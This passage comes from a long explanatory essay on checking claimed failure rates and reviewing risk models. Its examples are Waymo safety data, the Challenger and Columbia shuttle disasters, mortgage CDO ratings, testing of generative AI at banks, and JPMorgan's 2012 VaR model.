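The record isn't free of deaths, though. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo was turning into a car park. The rider fell in front of another car and died in hospital. Waymo may not have been at fault, but its comparisons with human drivers count crashes regardless of fault. With one fatal crash, the upper bound is 4.7 divided by 271.3 million miles, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and any other fatal crash would raise it. The record is therefore compatible with a death rate anywhere from far below the national average to well above it.

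The answer is much clearer for less severe crashes. The first three rows of this table are Waymo's published crash rates, and its benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas, multiplied by the miles driven. The last row uses the national death rate, which is a rough comparison because it includes motorways and country roads.

| Outcome | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, same distance |
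|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | about 79 | about 437 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Death | at least 1 | about 3 |

The upper bound on three serious crashes is only about eight, so luck can't explain the gap between 3 and 58. The difference between 1 and 3 deaths could easily be luck. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

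Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is therefore right about deaths, but the evidence on injuries is now strong for the places where Waymo drives. That limit matters because, as analysts caution in Quartz (2026), the cars operate only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

Stronger claims about deaths would take far longer to support. To show a death rate one tenth of the national average, Waymo would need about 2.7 billion miles without a single death. The fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need another twelve years. A growing fleet would reach that total sooner, but Waymo will have changed its software many times by then.

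The current total already has this problem, because it combines miles from every version of the software. Waymo argues that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are fair when measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but they don't help much in judging a new release, which starts with no miles on public roads. Waymo approves new releases through a separate process, which a regulator would need to examine as well as the mileage.

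An independent study broadly supports these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

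The IIHS researchers could not calculate a rate for any company except Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Without the mileage, n, nobody can apply the rule of three, and a company with no reported crashes may just not have driven far. Requiring companies to report mileage would cost little, and regulators would learn more from it than from most refinements to the crash reports.

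### When the argument itself may be wrong

Many probability estimates for rare disasters come from an argument, such as a physical theory or a chain of engineering assumptions, rather than from counting trials. Such an argument can produce a probability as low as its author likes, and the rule of three doesn't limit it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the chance that an argument of this kind is wrong. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has really calculated P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The probability that an oversight body needs is P(X):

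P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is still only 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure. If the expert had calculated one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Once the calculated risk is small enough, only a better check of the argument can change the total much.

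The safety of particle colliders is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. The paper argues that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is much larger than the estimate itself. This doesn't make the collider dangerous, but the extreme smallness of the estimate adds almost no reassurance, so a court or regulator should ask how the physicists could have made a mistake and what would follow if they had.

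The chance of a flaw may well be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite Cokol and colleagues (2007), who estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted. García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, most of them in rounding or transcription.

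Ord and colleagues assess the theory, the model built from it, and the calculation separately, which makes the chance of a flaw easier to judge. An asteroid forecast might use the right theory of gravity but leave out a planet that matters, or include every planet and still contain a coding error. If reviewers judge the theory 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.5%, the whole argument has about a 98.4% chance of being sound. The chance of a flaw is then about 1.6%, which raises the one-in-a-billion estimate to about 16 in a million.

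Correcting a flaw in an argument could lower or raise a risk estimate of 30%, but there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so nearly any correction to an estimate that low goes upwards. Under the formula, a second argument can still help support a low estimate if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But two arguments from the same field often share data and assumptions, so they may not be independent.

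The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. An opponent of a project could pick a high number and make almost anything look reckless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this worry called Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims such an enormous harm that even a tiny probability seems to justify a ban. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but that reply isn't available for a collider. Reviewers can limit the problem by requiring both sides to explain their value for P(X|not A). They can also keep the method for large-scale disasters, because an extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the harm is a billion deaths but not when it is a house fire.

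### A worst-case bound

The same reasoning applies to an engineer's confidence in a system. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system fails at most 1 time in 1,000 when needed. Entering 0.001 in the plant's risk model as the system's failure probability would ignore the 1% chance that it fails more often than that.

Bishop and colleagues worked out in 2011 how bad the neglected part could be. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly 0.001 if the assessors are right, and the system fails every time if they are wrong:

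0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

The assessors' confidence therefore supports an expected failure rate of only about 1 in 90, and nearly all of that rate comes from the 1% of doubt. In this worst case, the expected rate cannot fall below the doubt, so a claim of 1 in 100,000 would require assessors to be more than 99.999% confident. That level of confidence would be hard to justify for a complex system.

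When assessors already have good engineering evidence, a small amount of testing improves this bound a lot. A system that always fails would fail its first test. If the shutdown system passes 100 realistic, independent tests, the worst case that remains for the doubtful 1% is a failure rate of around 1 in 100, and that case has also become less likely. The expected rate drops from 0.011 to just over 0.001. More testing then does little until the number of tests reaches the thousands, as the rule of three would suggest.

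### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

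The shuttle had flown 24 times before without a loss. By the rule of three, this showed only that the chance of a loss on each flight was probably below 1 in 8. To support their estimates from flights alone, the managers would have needed about 300,000 clean flights for their 1 in 100,000, and the engineers about 300 for their 1 in 100. The record also favoured neither estimate by much, because the chance of 24 clean flights is 79% at the engineers' rate and almost 100% at the managers' rate.

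The accident on the 25th flight changed this. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% on the engineers' estimate and 0.025% on the managers'. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of almost 900, whereas the 24 earlier successes had favoured the managers' by a factor of about 1.3. One failure can outweigh a long run of successes. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

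Better evidence was available at the time from other rockets. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The engineers assumed the shuttle was about four times safer than those rockets. The managers assumed it was about 4,000 times safer, and they had no evidence for an improvement that large.

It is hard to say how much the managers' number affected the decision to launch, but they heard objections against that background. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned against launching in the cold. Their evidence was damaged O-rings and some worrying test results, not a failure probability. Such a warning looks like excessive caution to someone who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000. If the managers had started from 1 in 100, they would have had good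 reason to wait for a warmer day.

Oversight bodies should not ignore an estimate just because it has no large trials behind it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers had no such trials either, and that decision-makers often have to draw rough probabilities from expert judgment because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers' number was better because they could connect it to evidence about real rockets.

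### Near misses and prior knowledge

Critics can fairly object that the rule of three ignores most of what engineers know, because it counts only failures. Near misses are much more common than disasters, and engineers already know something about any new dam or aircraft. The objection is partly right, and Waymo's record is a case where it holds. If human drivers have about 58 serious crashes for every 3 deaths, that is roughly one death per 19 serious crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 3 or so serious crashes imply about 0.15 deaths, which is one twentieth of the national rate and far lower than the count of deaths alone can show.

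But this assumes that driverless cars turn serious crashes into deaths at the same rate as human drivers. In explaining why it counts deaths and serious injuries together, Waymo notes that a new technology causing fatal crashes but hardly any serious injuries would look much safer than it was if only the injuries were counted. At least one death where the ratio predicts 0.15 isn't enough to reject the ratio, since that would happen by chance about one time in seven, but it doesn't confirm the ratio either.

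Waymo's researchers have also tested its software in simulation. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the software. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes between human drivers, but it can't include accidents that only a driverless car would cause. A set of human crashes is unlikely to include many that begin like one in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that another car swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The people in the truck escaped with back pain.

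Near misses can also weaken a claim. On several flights before *Challenger*, hot gas had damaged O-rings in the boosters. Managers were somewhat reassured that the damaged seals had held, while Boisjoly saw the damage as a warning. Boisjoly's interpretation was better, because the design didn't allow for any damage. The earlier flights gave a fairly good idea of how often hot gas reached the seals. But nobody knew how often a damaged seal would fail, particularly in the cold, and the 24 successful flights provided very little evidence about that.

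Prior knowledge is most useful when a system behaves smoothly. If a steel beam holds twice its expected load, engineers have good reason to trust it at the normal load, because strength doesn't change abruptly between the two. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software gives no such assurance. A program can handle a million transactions and fail on the next because of an odd combination of inputs, and running it under heavy load doesn't reveal how close it is to failing. In their analysis, combining a good development history with a long clean test supports more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

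An oversight body can ask how much of a claim rests on the failure count and how much on other evidence. The payment vendor claimed 1 error in 100,000, but the bank's test supports only 3 in 10,000, so the vendor needs other evidence that the rate is 30 times lower. Results from other banks might supply it, if they use the same version for similar payments. NASA's managers needed other evidence for a factor of more than 10,000, and the record of earlier rockets was evidence against their claim.

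## Examining a model's design, data and range of use

When a claimed failure rate is far lower than the past record can support, the claim rests mostly on the risk model, so reviewers have to examine the model closely. They start with its purpose and assumptions. Then they check its data and code, test it with changed and extreme inputs, compare it with another model, and define the range in which people may rely on it.

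The credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 are a useful case because something went wrong at nearly every step. Banks pooled large numbers of loans and sold claims on the payments in slices called tranches. The junior tranche took the first losses, and the senior tranche lost nothing until losses had wiped out the tranches below it. Many of these securities were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which could hold bonds, loans or tranches of other securities. Rating agencies used models to estimate how likely each tranche was to default, and rated the safest AAA. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that about 60% of such products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the tranches it had rated AAA in CDOs built from mortgage and other consumer debt.

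### Purpose and assumptions

In their 2011 guidance for banks, the Federal Reserve and OCC ask model developers to start with a clear statement of purpose. Reviewers can then compare what the model estimates with what the decision requires. The worst problem they can find at this step is that the model estimates the wrong quantity.

A credit rating reflects how likely a security is to default, or how much it should lose on average, but not the economic conditions in which it would default. A company can fail through its own bad luck in a good year, but Coval and colleagues show that a senior tranche of a well-diversified pool fails mainly when the whole economy does badly. Even if ratings were accurate, an investor couldn't use them to tell which holdings would survive a recession.

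Citigroup made a similar mistake with liquidity puts, in which it promised, for a fee, to buy the short-term debt of certain CDOs if nobody else would. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* recounts that Citigroup's approval committee judged the product low-risk because the underlying collateral looked sound, and did not consider a general market disruption. Investors would be most likely to stop buying the debt during such a disruption, so the committee had assessed the wrong risk. The OCC knew about the puts, but its enforcement order at the time dealt only with whether the bank had a process for reviewing them.

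Reviewers then list the model's assumptions and ask what evidence supports each one and how much the model's output would change if it were false. They should worry most about an assumption that has little evidence and a large effect on the output. For pooled loans, that assumption is how strongly defaults are correlated.

Take 100 loans of equal size, each with a 5% chance of defaulting this year, and suppose that a defaulted loan pays nothing. The senior tranche starts to lose money once more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of exactly k defaults is

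C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of 100. Adding this up for every k from 21 to 100 gives about 2 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1 year in 10 is a crisis year, in which each loan has a 27.5% chance of default, and that the chance is 2.5% in other years. The average is still 5%, because 0.1 × 27.5% + 0.9 × 2.5% = 5%. In an ordinary year, more than 20 defaults practically never happen. In a crisis year, the chance is about 94%. The overall chance is therefore

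0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, which is more than four million times the first answer.

| Defaults out of 100 loans | Chance if defaults are independent | Chance with crisis years |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 38% | 14% |
| More than 10 | 1.1% | 10% |
| More than 20 | 2 in 100 million | 9% |
| More than 30 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 2.5% |

The top row changes in the opposite direction from the others. With a shared cause, most years have fewer defaults than average, so small losses become less likely, while large ones become far more likely. This moves risk from the junior tranche, whose buyers expect losses, to the senior tranche, whose buyers don't.

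The rating agencies did not assume full independence, so their error was smaller than the one in the table. But they were used to rating companies one at a time, which had never required them to estimate how defaults were connected. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, say a main cause of the failure was overreliance on models that missed default correlation across the whole economy, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal. They add that the CDOs were so alike that one mistake in a rating model affected many of them. Subprime borrowers (those with poor or short credit histories) also defaulted more often than the models predicted, and agencies sometimes changed their models' results by hand.

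### Data and code

In the example, the chance that ten years of historical records contain no crisis year is 0.9^10, or 35%. An analyst using records without a crisis year would find a default rate of 2.5% and no sign that defaults cluster, and would get both the average and the correlation wrong.

The records for subprime mortgages covered a period that was short as well as calm. Coval and colleagues report that lenders made $96.8 billion of these loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the lending was too recent to have a default history. Over the same decade, loans also grew larger relative to house prices, and more borrowers provided little or no proof of income. If the data describe different borrowers from the new ones, or cover only good years, a reviewer should treat the model's output for the new borrowers as a guess. The 2011 guidance does allow developers to use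 substitute data when they have nothing better, if they identify and justify the substitution.

Reviewers can check code by giving it problems they can solve by hand. Suppose a pool holds two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior tranche fails only if both default. The program should calculate the tranche's chance of failure as 1% if the defaults are independent and 10% if the bonds always default together. Any other answer means the code doesn't do what the documentation describes. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted banks to log every change to a model's code and restrict who can make changes. They warned that spreadsheets built by the people who use them are especially prone to error.

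A coding error in a model of rare losses can survive for years because there are few outcomes to check the model against. In May 2008, Moody's acknowledged that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. Checking simple cases may not reveal such a bug, but it takes little work and requires no failure data.

### Sensitivity, extreme values and rival models

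In a sensitivity test, reviewers change an input slightly and see how much the output changes. If an input error too small to notice would reverse the decision, the model can't support that decision.

Coval and colleagues ran such a test on simulated securities. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and divided each pool into three tranches. Then they put the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided that into three tranches too. Under the original assumptions, the middle tranche of the new pool was rated AAA. When they raised the bonds' chance of default from 5% to 7.5%, its rating fell to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. At 10%, the tranche lost half of its expected payoff and its rating fell below the lowest grade on the scale.

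Nobody could have estimated the default rate of a new class of borrowers to within 2.5 percentage points, so a AAA rating for that tranche had no sound basis. The senior tranches of the original pools were much less sensitive to the default rate. Doubling it reduced their expected payoff by only 0.01%, although their rating still fell to A+. The danger came mostly from pooling tranches a second time. Securities backed by other pooled securities grew from 2.6% of the CDO market in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

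The 2011 guidance also recommends changing several inputs at once, which matters because errors in different inputs can have a common cause. When house prices fell, many subprime borrowers defaulted at the same time, and lenders recovered less from each default because so many homes were for sale.

Reviewers can use extreme inputs to find where a model stops working. A reviewer might enter a nationwide 30% fall in house prices and see whether the estimated losses rise. If they hardly move, or if the program has no place to enter a fall, the reviewer has found a limit to report. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors discovered that a model used by the rating agency Fitch assumed that house prices would keep rising. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that trillions of dollars of securities depended on just two things, whether borrowers could pay and whether house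 prices held, and Fitch's model had fixed the second.

Benchmarking, or comparing a model with a rival, can expose a weak assumption before any losses occur. The Federal Reserve and OCC advise banks to investigate large differences without presuming that either model is right. The crisis-year calculation above is too crude for pricing securities, but it takes only a few minutes. If a reviewer found that its result differed from the official model's by a factor of millions, they would know which assumption to ask about.

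Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because rival models may share a method as well as data. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that two or three agencies had rated more than 80% of the tranches they studied, but the CDO models that Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch distributed were all versions of one method, the copula model. It draws correlated random numbers, one for each borrower, and counts a default whenever a number falls below a set level. If that method understates how often borrowers default together, all three agencies will tend to make the same error.

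### Columbia and the limits of the Crater tool

The last step is to write down the range of inputs that the evidence covers. Most models will still produce a number for inputs outside that range, and nothing about the number shows that it is less reliable. Current guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. NASA's experience with the space shuttle *Columbia* illustrates why.

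The space shuttle *Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day and had two weeks to work out how serious it was. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

An engineer at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage with a tool called Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In Crater, the predicted depth is proportional to L^0.45 × d^0.55, where L is the length of the debris and d is its diameter. Doubling both therefore doubles the depth, whether the debris is the size of a pencil or a suitcase. Engineers had checked the equation only against small pieces, and only on single tiles, because they didn't believe that anything larger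 could hit the shuttle. The report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares the tool's validated limits with the values in the analysis:

| Input | Validated limits | *Columbia* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
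| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam's shape, density and speed were all within the limits, but it was 400 times larger than anything in the tests. The engineers knew it was far larger, and at the time they thought the difference was 640 times.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which meant that hot gas could reach the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. The weaker one was that Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, so they regarded it as a conservative tool. Those tests didn't show whether it would also overestimate the damage from large pieces. The other reason was that the equation left out a dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which they expected to stop the foam. This had some basis in physics, but nobody had tested whether the layer would stop a block of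 foam that size.

The engineers treated the wing's leading edge, which had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles, in much the same way. A similar equation, based on tests with ice, indicated that debris would penetrate the panels at angles above 15 degrees. Of 15 possible impacts they modelled, one hit the panels, at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, a limit just high enough to rule out penetration in that one case. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody did any further analysis of the panels.

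The foam had made a hole in the leading edge. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) describes a test that July in which an impact punched a similar hole. Since the fatal damage was not to the tiles, nobody knows whether Crater's prediction for them was right. But the engineers had received two warnings from equations used outside their tested range, and had relied on judgment to discount both.

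The 2011 bank guidance describes this problem in finance. It warns that a conservative assumption may not stay conservative in other conditions, and that excessive conservatism can lead users to discount a model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted banks to define and measure how conservative a model is. For Crater, this would have meant stating how far it overestimated damage at each size tested, and giving no estimate for any size above 3 cubic inches.

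When a model can't give a usable answer, people should look for other evidence. Engineers made three separate requests for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers declined to pursue them. Without the pictures, the engineers couldn't prove that the shuttle was in danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers expected them to prove this, although engineers normally had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

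The warning about Crater's range also failed to reach the mission's senior managers. On 24 January, the engineers told a manager that they were using the tool far outside its database. An hour later, he summarised their work for the senior managers without slides. He mentioned uncertainty about the size of the foam and where it had hit, but not about Crater itself. Nobody asked a technical question. Analysts should therefore state a model's limits next to its result, in the same sentence if possible, so that anyone who repeats the result also repeats the limits.

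### AI systems whose workings nobody can read

A reviewer could read Crater's equation and see that it had no term for the dense layer, but a large language model has no list of assumptions to check. It contains billions of numbers that developers set through training, and its training data are too extensive to inspect. When vendors of conventional models keep their code secret, the 2011 guidance tells banks to rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarking. The current guidance excludes generative AI, but for some other models it goes further and accepts that a review of theory may be less practical than benchmarking or measures of interpretability, which show how a model's inputs affect its output.

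Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, proposed extending the 2011 approach to generative AI. They work at the bank Wells Fargo but write in their own names. Where a validator would normally examine the theory, they suggest reviewing published research on the underlying language model, the reasons for choosing it, and the wording of developers' instructions to it. They also suggest that developers compare the system with a simpler one. If a program that copies key sentences from a customer complaint works about as well as one that writes a new summary, the bank has little reason to accept the extra risk of the one that writes.

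Most of the scheme consists of testing the system's behaviour:

- **Changed wording.** Testers replace words with synonyms or add spelling mistakes. The meaning of the output should stay the same.
- **Weak spots.** Testers group inputs by topic or style and score each group separately. If a system gets 99% of 950 English complaints right and 60% of 50 Spanish ones, its overall score is still 97%.
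- **Invented facts.** One method checks whether the source text contradicts the output. Another has the system answer the same request several times and looks for disagreements.
- **Offensive or biased language.** A second AI system screens a large sample of outputs.

Here the bank is testing an AI system, and the test results serve as its risk model. If 3% of the sampled summaries contain an invented fact, the bank estimates that about 3% of future summaries will. The estimate is reliable only if the sample resembles the bank's real documents and the scoring is accurate.

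People can't read every output, so banks want automatic scoring, often by another language model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues insist that people check a sample of the scores. Suppose an automatic checker flags 100 of 5,000 summaries, or 2%. Staff read all 100 and find that 80 are wrong. They also read 300 of the 4,900 unflagged summaries and find that 6 are wrong, or 2%, which suggests about 98 of the unflagged summaries are wrong. The estimated error rate is then about 178 in 5,000, or 3.6%. Because the estimate for unflagged summaries is based on only six errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

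Some errors will escape every automatic method. A system that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every answer, so a test that looks for disagreement between answers will miss it. A checker built on the same language model may have learned the same falsehood. This is the same problem as with the three rating agencies. The best protection is checks by people who know the subject.

Benchmark scores are also unreliable if the test questions were in the training data, because a high score may then show only that the system was trained on the answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to verify the data behind a large language model, so a bank often can't rule this out. The bank can reduce the risk by writing new questions from its own recent documents and keeping them private.

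Interpretability measures mostly explain one output at a time. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular result. They might show that low income was the main reason a model gave one applicant a high risk of default. Even many such explanations don't show that the model will treat the next applicant the same way. With text, these methods need a lot of computing power and tend to score single words, although the meaning may depend on the whole sentence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider explaining a generative system's overall behaviour a much harder, unsolved problem that may require a new definition of explanation.

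Finding the edge of the tested range is also harder. A reviewer could see that *Columbia*'s foam was 6 inches thick and that Crater's validated range stopped at 2 inches. A customer's letter has no comparable measurement. Software can estimate how similar two texts are, but it may rate two letters as almost identical when a single "not" reverses the meaning. A bank can reduce this problem by approving the system for one narrow task, such as summarising complaints about card payments, and blocking everything else, which is one of the controls Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest. The bank then knows which task it has tested, although it still doesn't know where the system would start to fail.

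## Arranging independent review

The engineers who used Crater knew they were applying it far outside its tested range, but the senior managers of *Columbia*'s mission never heard this. Finding a fault in a risk model does little good unless the person who finds it can get the model changed or stop others from relying on it. The 2011 bank guidance called such review "effective challenge" and described it as depending on the reviewer's competence, incentives and influence. An oversight body can check all three before relying on a review.

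### Tests of competence, incentive and influence

A good test of competence is to hide known errors in a copy of a model and count how many the reviewers find. A bank might plant five in a mortgage model, some in the code and some in the choice of data, such as a sample that leaves out the last recession. Reviewers who catch the coding errors but accept the sample may be able to check a calculation without knowing enough about mortgages to tell whether it makes sense. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, because a reviewer who misses 45% of such errors would still find all five about 5% of the time. So the bank should repeat the test with new errors. It should also ask reviewers to explain why a new model's results differ from the old one's.

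To assess a reviewer's incentives, an oversight body can write down what the reviewer would gain or lose by approving a model and by rejecting it. Suppose a consultancy charges a bank $200,000 per review and does four a year. Rejecting a model could cost the consultancy $800,000 a year in future work, while approving a bad model of rare losses will probably cost it nothing for years. Much of this pressure could be removed if a supervisor, rather than the bank, chose the consultancy for a fixed term and at a fixed fee. If the reviewer is an employee, the oversight body can record who sets their pay and who can dismiss them. The current guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommends clear accountability where development and validation groups have conflicting incentives, but lets the bank choose the remedy.

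Reviewers' influence is easiest to judge by taking the last ten objections they raised shortly before a planned launch and counting how often the launch was postponed. This reveals more than the record that the 2011 guidance suggested keeping of models that changed because of validation, since a bank can fill such a record with small corrections. Conditions attached to approvals are also worth checking. If a bank approved 40 models on condition that developers fix something, and 30 of the fixes are overdue while all 40 models are in use, the developers have learned that they can ignore the reviewers.

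### Four ways to arrange a review

| Arrangement | Who pays the reviewers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit inside the firm | The firm | Daily access to code, data and staff | Managers who want the model approved may outrank the reviewers |
| Hired outside reviewer | Usually the firm | Scarce skills and knowledge of other firms' models | Needs the firm for access and future work |
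| Firm's employees acting for the regulator | The firm | The best knowledge of a new design | The employees serve both the firm and the regulator |
| Regulator's own staff | The regulator | Legal power, and no stake in the firm's profits | Few specialists, who depend on what the firm sends |

A large bank needs its own validation unit. If it has 500 models and a full review takes 300 hours, reviewing each model once takes 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 90 people. No supervisor could supply that many people to every bank. Internal auditors check whether the unit is doing its job, but under the current guidance they generally don't repeat the validation.

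Outside reviewers are most useful when nobody in the firm except the developers understands a model. They may also find it easier to deliver bad news, since they don't have to work with the developers afterwards. Under the current guidance, a bank is expected to oversee their work and fit it into its own risk management, so hiring them doesn't relieve the bank of responsibility.

Delegation lets a regulator use expertise it could never afford to hire. An aircraft maker's engineers have spent years on a new flight-control system before the regulator sees it. Only the regulator's own staff can compare several firms' models and refuse permission for the bad ones. These arrangements work better in combination. For example, a firm's own unit could review every important model while the regulator's staff redo a random sample of the reviews from scratch.

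### JPMorgan's new VaR model

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's separate model review unit approved a flawed value-at-risk model for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of excess deposits. The office's London traders had built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on emails, recorded calls and interviews to reconstruct how the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

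Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, built the new VaR model, although he had never designed one before. He told investigators that his wider project aimed to lower the CIO's risk-weighted assets, and that he had been rushed by his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo sent the head of the CIO a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, of which $7 billion would come from changing models and only $2 billion from cutting the portfolio.

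The traders believed the old model exaggerated their risk, and they had some evidence. Losses should exceed a one-day 95% VaR on 12 or 13 trading days a year, but Hagan said the bank's losses had not done so once in the previous year. If the model were accurate and the days independent, the chance of that would be about 3 in a million. The old figure was therefore probably too high for that year, but the bank still needed to test the new model against actual losses to find out whether half that figure was right.

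| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2012 | The CIO exceeds its VaR limit of $95 million and pushes the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. |
| 20 January | The CIO's chief risk officer tells his superior that the most important remedy is the new model, which should cut the CIO's VaR by 44%. |
| 23 January | Martin-Artajo tells Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's chief executive and chief risk officer raise its limit to $140 million until the end of the month. |
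| 27 January | Staff agree by email to start using the model if January's tests look all right, even before the review is complete. |
| 30 January | The reviewers approve the model. The CIO's VaR falls from $132 million to $66 million. |
| End of March | The portfolio has grown from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion, measured by the net face value of its contracts. |
| May | The bank goes back to the old model. |

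The reviewers noted that the calculation relied on spreadsheets filled in by hand, and they told the CIO to automate it. But they accepted a plan that had no completion date and didn't follow up, and the CIO never carried it out.

They also didn't compare the two models' results, although the bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. A comparison would have led them to ask why the new model's VaR was lower, when Hagan's description of his method implied it should be higher. He later admitted that he didn't know exactly why. The bank eventually found a calculation error that had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, or how much prices move. The error is about the right size to explain the fall in VaR, though it may not explain all of it.

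The bank also left the CIO's value-at-risk (VaR) limit at $95 million. Staff had recommended cutting it to $70 million, but even that would have been too high, since the new model put the CIO's VaR at $66 million. To restrict the traders as much as before, the bank would have had to halve the limit to about $48 million. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, within the limit, while the old one gave $192 million.

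The bank sent its regulator, the OCC, copies of its emails about the change, but the examiners asked no questions at the time. In November 2012, after the losses, the OCC called the bank's management of VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice".

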